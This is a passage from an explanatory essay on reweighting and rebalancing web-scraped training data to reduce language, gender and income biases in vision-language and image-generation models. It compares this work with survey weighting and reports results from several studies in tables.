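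Together, the website and telephone surveys are worth 621 random answers, which cuts the typical error from 2.2 points with the telephone survey alone to 2.0. But the council has to estimate that the website is worth 121 of those answers, and its only evidence is the gap between the two surveys, which is uncertain.

Nandram and Rao (2023), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference When Integrating a Non-probability Sample and a Probability Sample*, do something similar by counting each answer in one of the samples as only a fraction of an answer. At a fraction of 1.1%, the council's 11,000 would count as 121. They tested this in simulations and on body-mass data from eight Californian counties, treating six counties as the large nonrandom sample and two as the small random one. The combined estimates were better than those from the small sample alone. The test was somewhat artificial, because the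 data for all eight counties came from one well-designed survey.

### Showing a model more of the rare languages

The simplest equivalent of weighting in model training is to show the model some examples more often. In the 100-billion-pair study, Wang and colleagues did this for seven rare languages: Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu. Together they made up 0.8% of the pages. The team raised each language to 1% of the training examples and drew the other 93% from the original mix. They then retrained the middle-sized model on each of the three dataset sizes, again for 100 billion examples. The table shows how often the model correctly matched photographs with their captions.

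| | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare languages, original mix | 12.3% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Rare languages, rebalanced | 21.2% | 28.0% | 29.9% |
| Other languages, original mix | 44.5% | 53.3% | 54.6% |
| Other languages, rebalanced | 43.8% | 52.5% | 54.3% |

For the rare languages, rebalancing 10 billion pairs worked better than collecting 100 billion without changing the mix. More data still helped after rebalancing, but with 100 billion pairs the model remained 24 points less accurate in the rare languages than in the others, compared with 30 points before.

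Accuracy in the other languages fell by less than a point, as did the average on Western tests. The average on the cultural tests rose by 0.7 points with 100 billion pairs but fell slightly with the two smaller datasets.

Rebalancing creates no new examples, so the model sees the same ones more often. Raising Telugu from 0.036% to 1% of training meant showing the same 360,000 or so pairs nearly 2,800 times each in the smallest dataset. Even so, the model's accuracy at finding the right Telugu caption rose from 3.9% to 19.0%. Repeating the whole dataset did not have this effect, so Telugu's share of training evidently mattered as well as the number of distinct examples.

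Māori shows the limit of this approach. Its share of the training data rose about a thousandfold, but even with 100 billion pairs the model found the right photograph for a Māori caption only 3.8% of the time, up from 0.4%. A language with so few examples probably needs new ones, which a developer may have to commission or look for outside the web.

Correcting the balance of languages changed other biases little. With 100 billion pairs, the model chose "male" for unrelated photographs 82.7% of the time, down from 85.5%. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street narrowed from 30.4 points to 27.8, mostly because accuracy fell for the richest. The gap between Europe and Africa in recognising everyday objects widened slightly, from 2.8 points to 3.5.

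### Balancing gender and occupation

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to correct gender bias directly. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 vision-language models on original and balanced versions of a web dataset. To balance the data, they used software to guess people's gender and occupation from the images and captions. An algorithm then gave each image-caption pair a probability of being kept, so that men and women would be equally common overall and within each occupation.

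If 900 pictures of pilots show men and 100 show women, for instance, the algorithm could keep all the pictures of women and one in nine of those of men. It also kept the probabilities as close to each other as possible and removed only about 10% of the dataset.

Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Training on more examples from the original mix did not reduce representation bias, and training longer on the original data increased association bias, probably because the model had more time to learn the stereotypes.

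The two biases responded differently to the timing of the correction. Representation bias depended mainly on the data used last, and using balanced data for only the final 10% of training reduced it substantially. Association bias changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whether the balanced data came first or last. A developer can therefore correct a general preference for "male" late in training, but has to start early to weaken the link between men and particular jobs.

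A model might still associate pilots with men indirectly, because cockpits look like machinery and other pictures link machinery with men. The team also tried balancing gender across a list of related things, including computers and briefcases. Compared with simple balancing, this reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many requirements at once.

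Balancing also made the models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. The algorithm had removed mainly pictures of people, which are rare in object tests and common in caption tests. In a final experiment, the team used a newer training method and removed poorly matched captions before balancing. Balancing then slightly improved results on both kinds of test.

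That last model was still considerably biased. Given a photograph of a man and one of a woman, it had to pick which person had a particular job. For the most lopsided job, the gap between choosing one gender and the other fell from 38.8 points to 29.9, or roughly from a 69–31 split to a 65–35 one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough alone, and recommend combining it with corrections during and after training.

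### Undoing the effect of a filter

When OpenAI prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, it used weights to repair the imbalance that its own filters for violent and sexual pictures had caused. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the filtered and unfiltered datasets to guess which dataset each had come from. The weight of a picture was then

weight = probability that it came from the unfiltered data / probability that it came from the filtered data.

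If the classifier gives a 75% chance that a picture is from the unfiltered data, pictures like it are about three times as common there as in the filtered data, so it should count three times. The calculation for the car sensors is nearly the same. OpenAI used a simple classifier because a powerful one might have learned to recognise the exact pictures the filter removed, instead of the broader kinds of picture that had become rarer.

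After weighting, the words "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original frequency in the captions, and the image generator behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

OpenAI was trying only to restore the balance of the unfiltered dataset, not to correct the bias towards male chief executives that this dataset had already produced. The weights also could not bring back kinds of pictures that the filter had removed completely.

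### Collecting from more languages

Developers can also change what they collect. *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), from Meta's FAIR laboratory and three universities, describes a vision-language model trained on captions in all languages instead of English alone. An English filter had previously discarded about 60% of the available image-caption pairs.

The team made lists of concepts in 329 languages, mostly from Wikipedia, and kept captions that mentioned at least one of them. It then limited how often common concepts could appear, so that they would not crowd out rare ones. Because the web has far more English than, say, Finnish, the team set a separate limit for each language so that rare concepts made up the same share of matches as in English, about 6%. In a test on a small model, using the English limit for every language lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 3.6 points.

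The table shows results for the largest model.

| Training data | Examples seen | ImageNet objects | Landmarks around the world | Dollar Street objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% |

With the same amount of training, adding data in languages other than English raised accuracy on landmarks by 13 points and lowered it on ImageNet by about one point. More than doubling the training turned that loss into a small gain. A smaller model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8% even with the extra training, which Meta FAIR attributes to the model's lack of capacity.

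The worldwide dataset was also about two and a half times as large, but size probably explains little of the gain on landmarks. In the 100-billion-pair study, increasing the data from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs while keeping the same mix raised accuracy on the same landmark collection by four points for the middle-sized model and eight for the largest.

Accuracy on household objects hardly changed. Including Bengali captions may add photos of monuments in Dhaka, but people everywhere photograph monuments more often than they photograph a poor family's stove. Collecting from more languages therefore broadens the sampling frame's coverage of languages much more than its coverage of income levels.

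Meta FAIR writes that including every language will "maximize diversity and minimize biases", and adds "More data, better models." Its evidence supports the diversity claim, at least for languages and landmarks, but it reports no tests of gender or racial bias.

### Who chooses the target

Nearly everyone accepts that a pollster forecasting an election should try to represent the people who will vote, but she still has to guess who those people are and choose which traits to match. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by party is controversial because people can change their party as well as their vote.

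Developers have no such agreed target, so each of these projects chose its own. OpenAI aimed for the balance of its unfiltered data, while Alabdulmohsin and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of men and women. Meta FAIR applied a proportion it had found in English to every other language. Wang and colleagues gave 1% each to Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, and Māori, which has perhaps two hundred thousand. If they had used shares of the world's population, Hindi would have received several times as much and Māori almost nothing.

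These choices serve different purposes, so none is simply a mistake. Someone who wants a model to describe today's workforce might match pictures of secretaries to employment statistics, which would keep most of them female. Someone who wants an image generator to avoid reinforcing the stereotype might prefer an even split. If a nearly extinct language's share of the data were based on its number of speakers, the model would be unable to use it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target in their algorithm open for this reason. They also say they do not settle which traits developers should balance or which associations are acceptable.

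In practice, the developer chooses the target proportions, often by choosing what to measure. Software that sorts people into men and women can balance only those two groups. If nobody has built a classifier for a group, or its members would rather not have software identify them, the group's share stays as it was in the scraped data. Leaving the data unadjusted is also a choice of target, because training then weights each group by how much it published and how much of that the crawler and filters kept.
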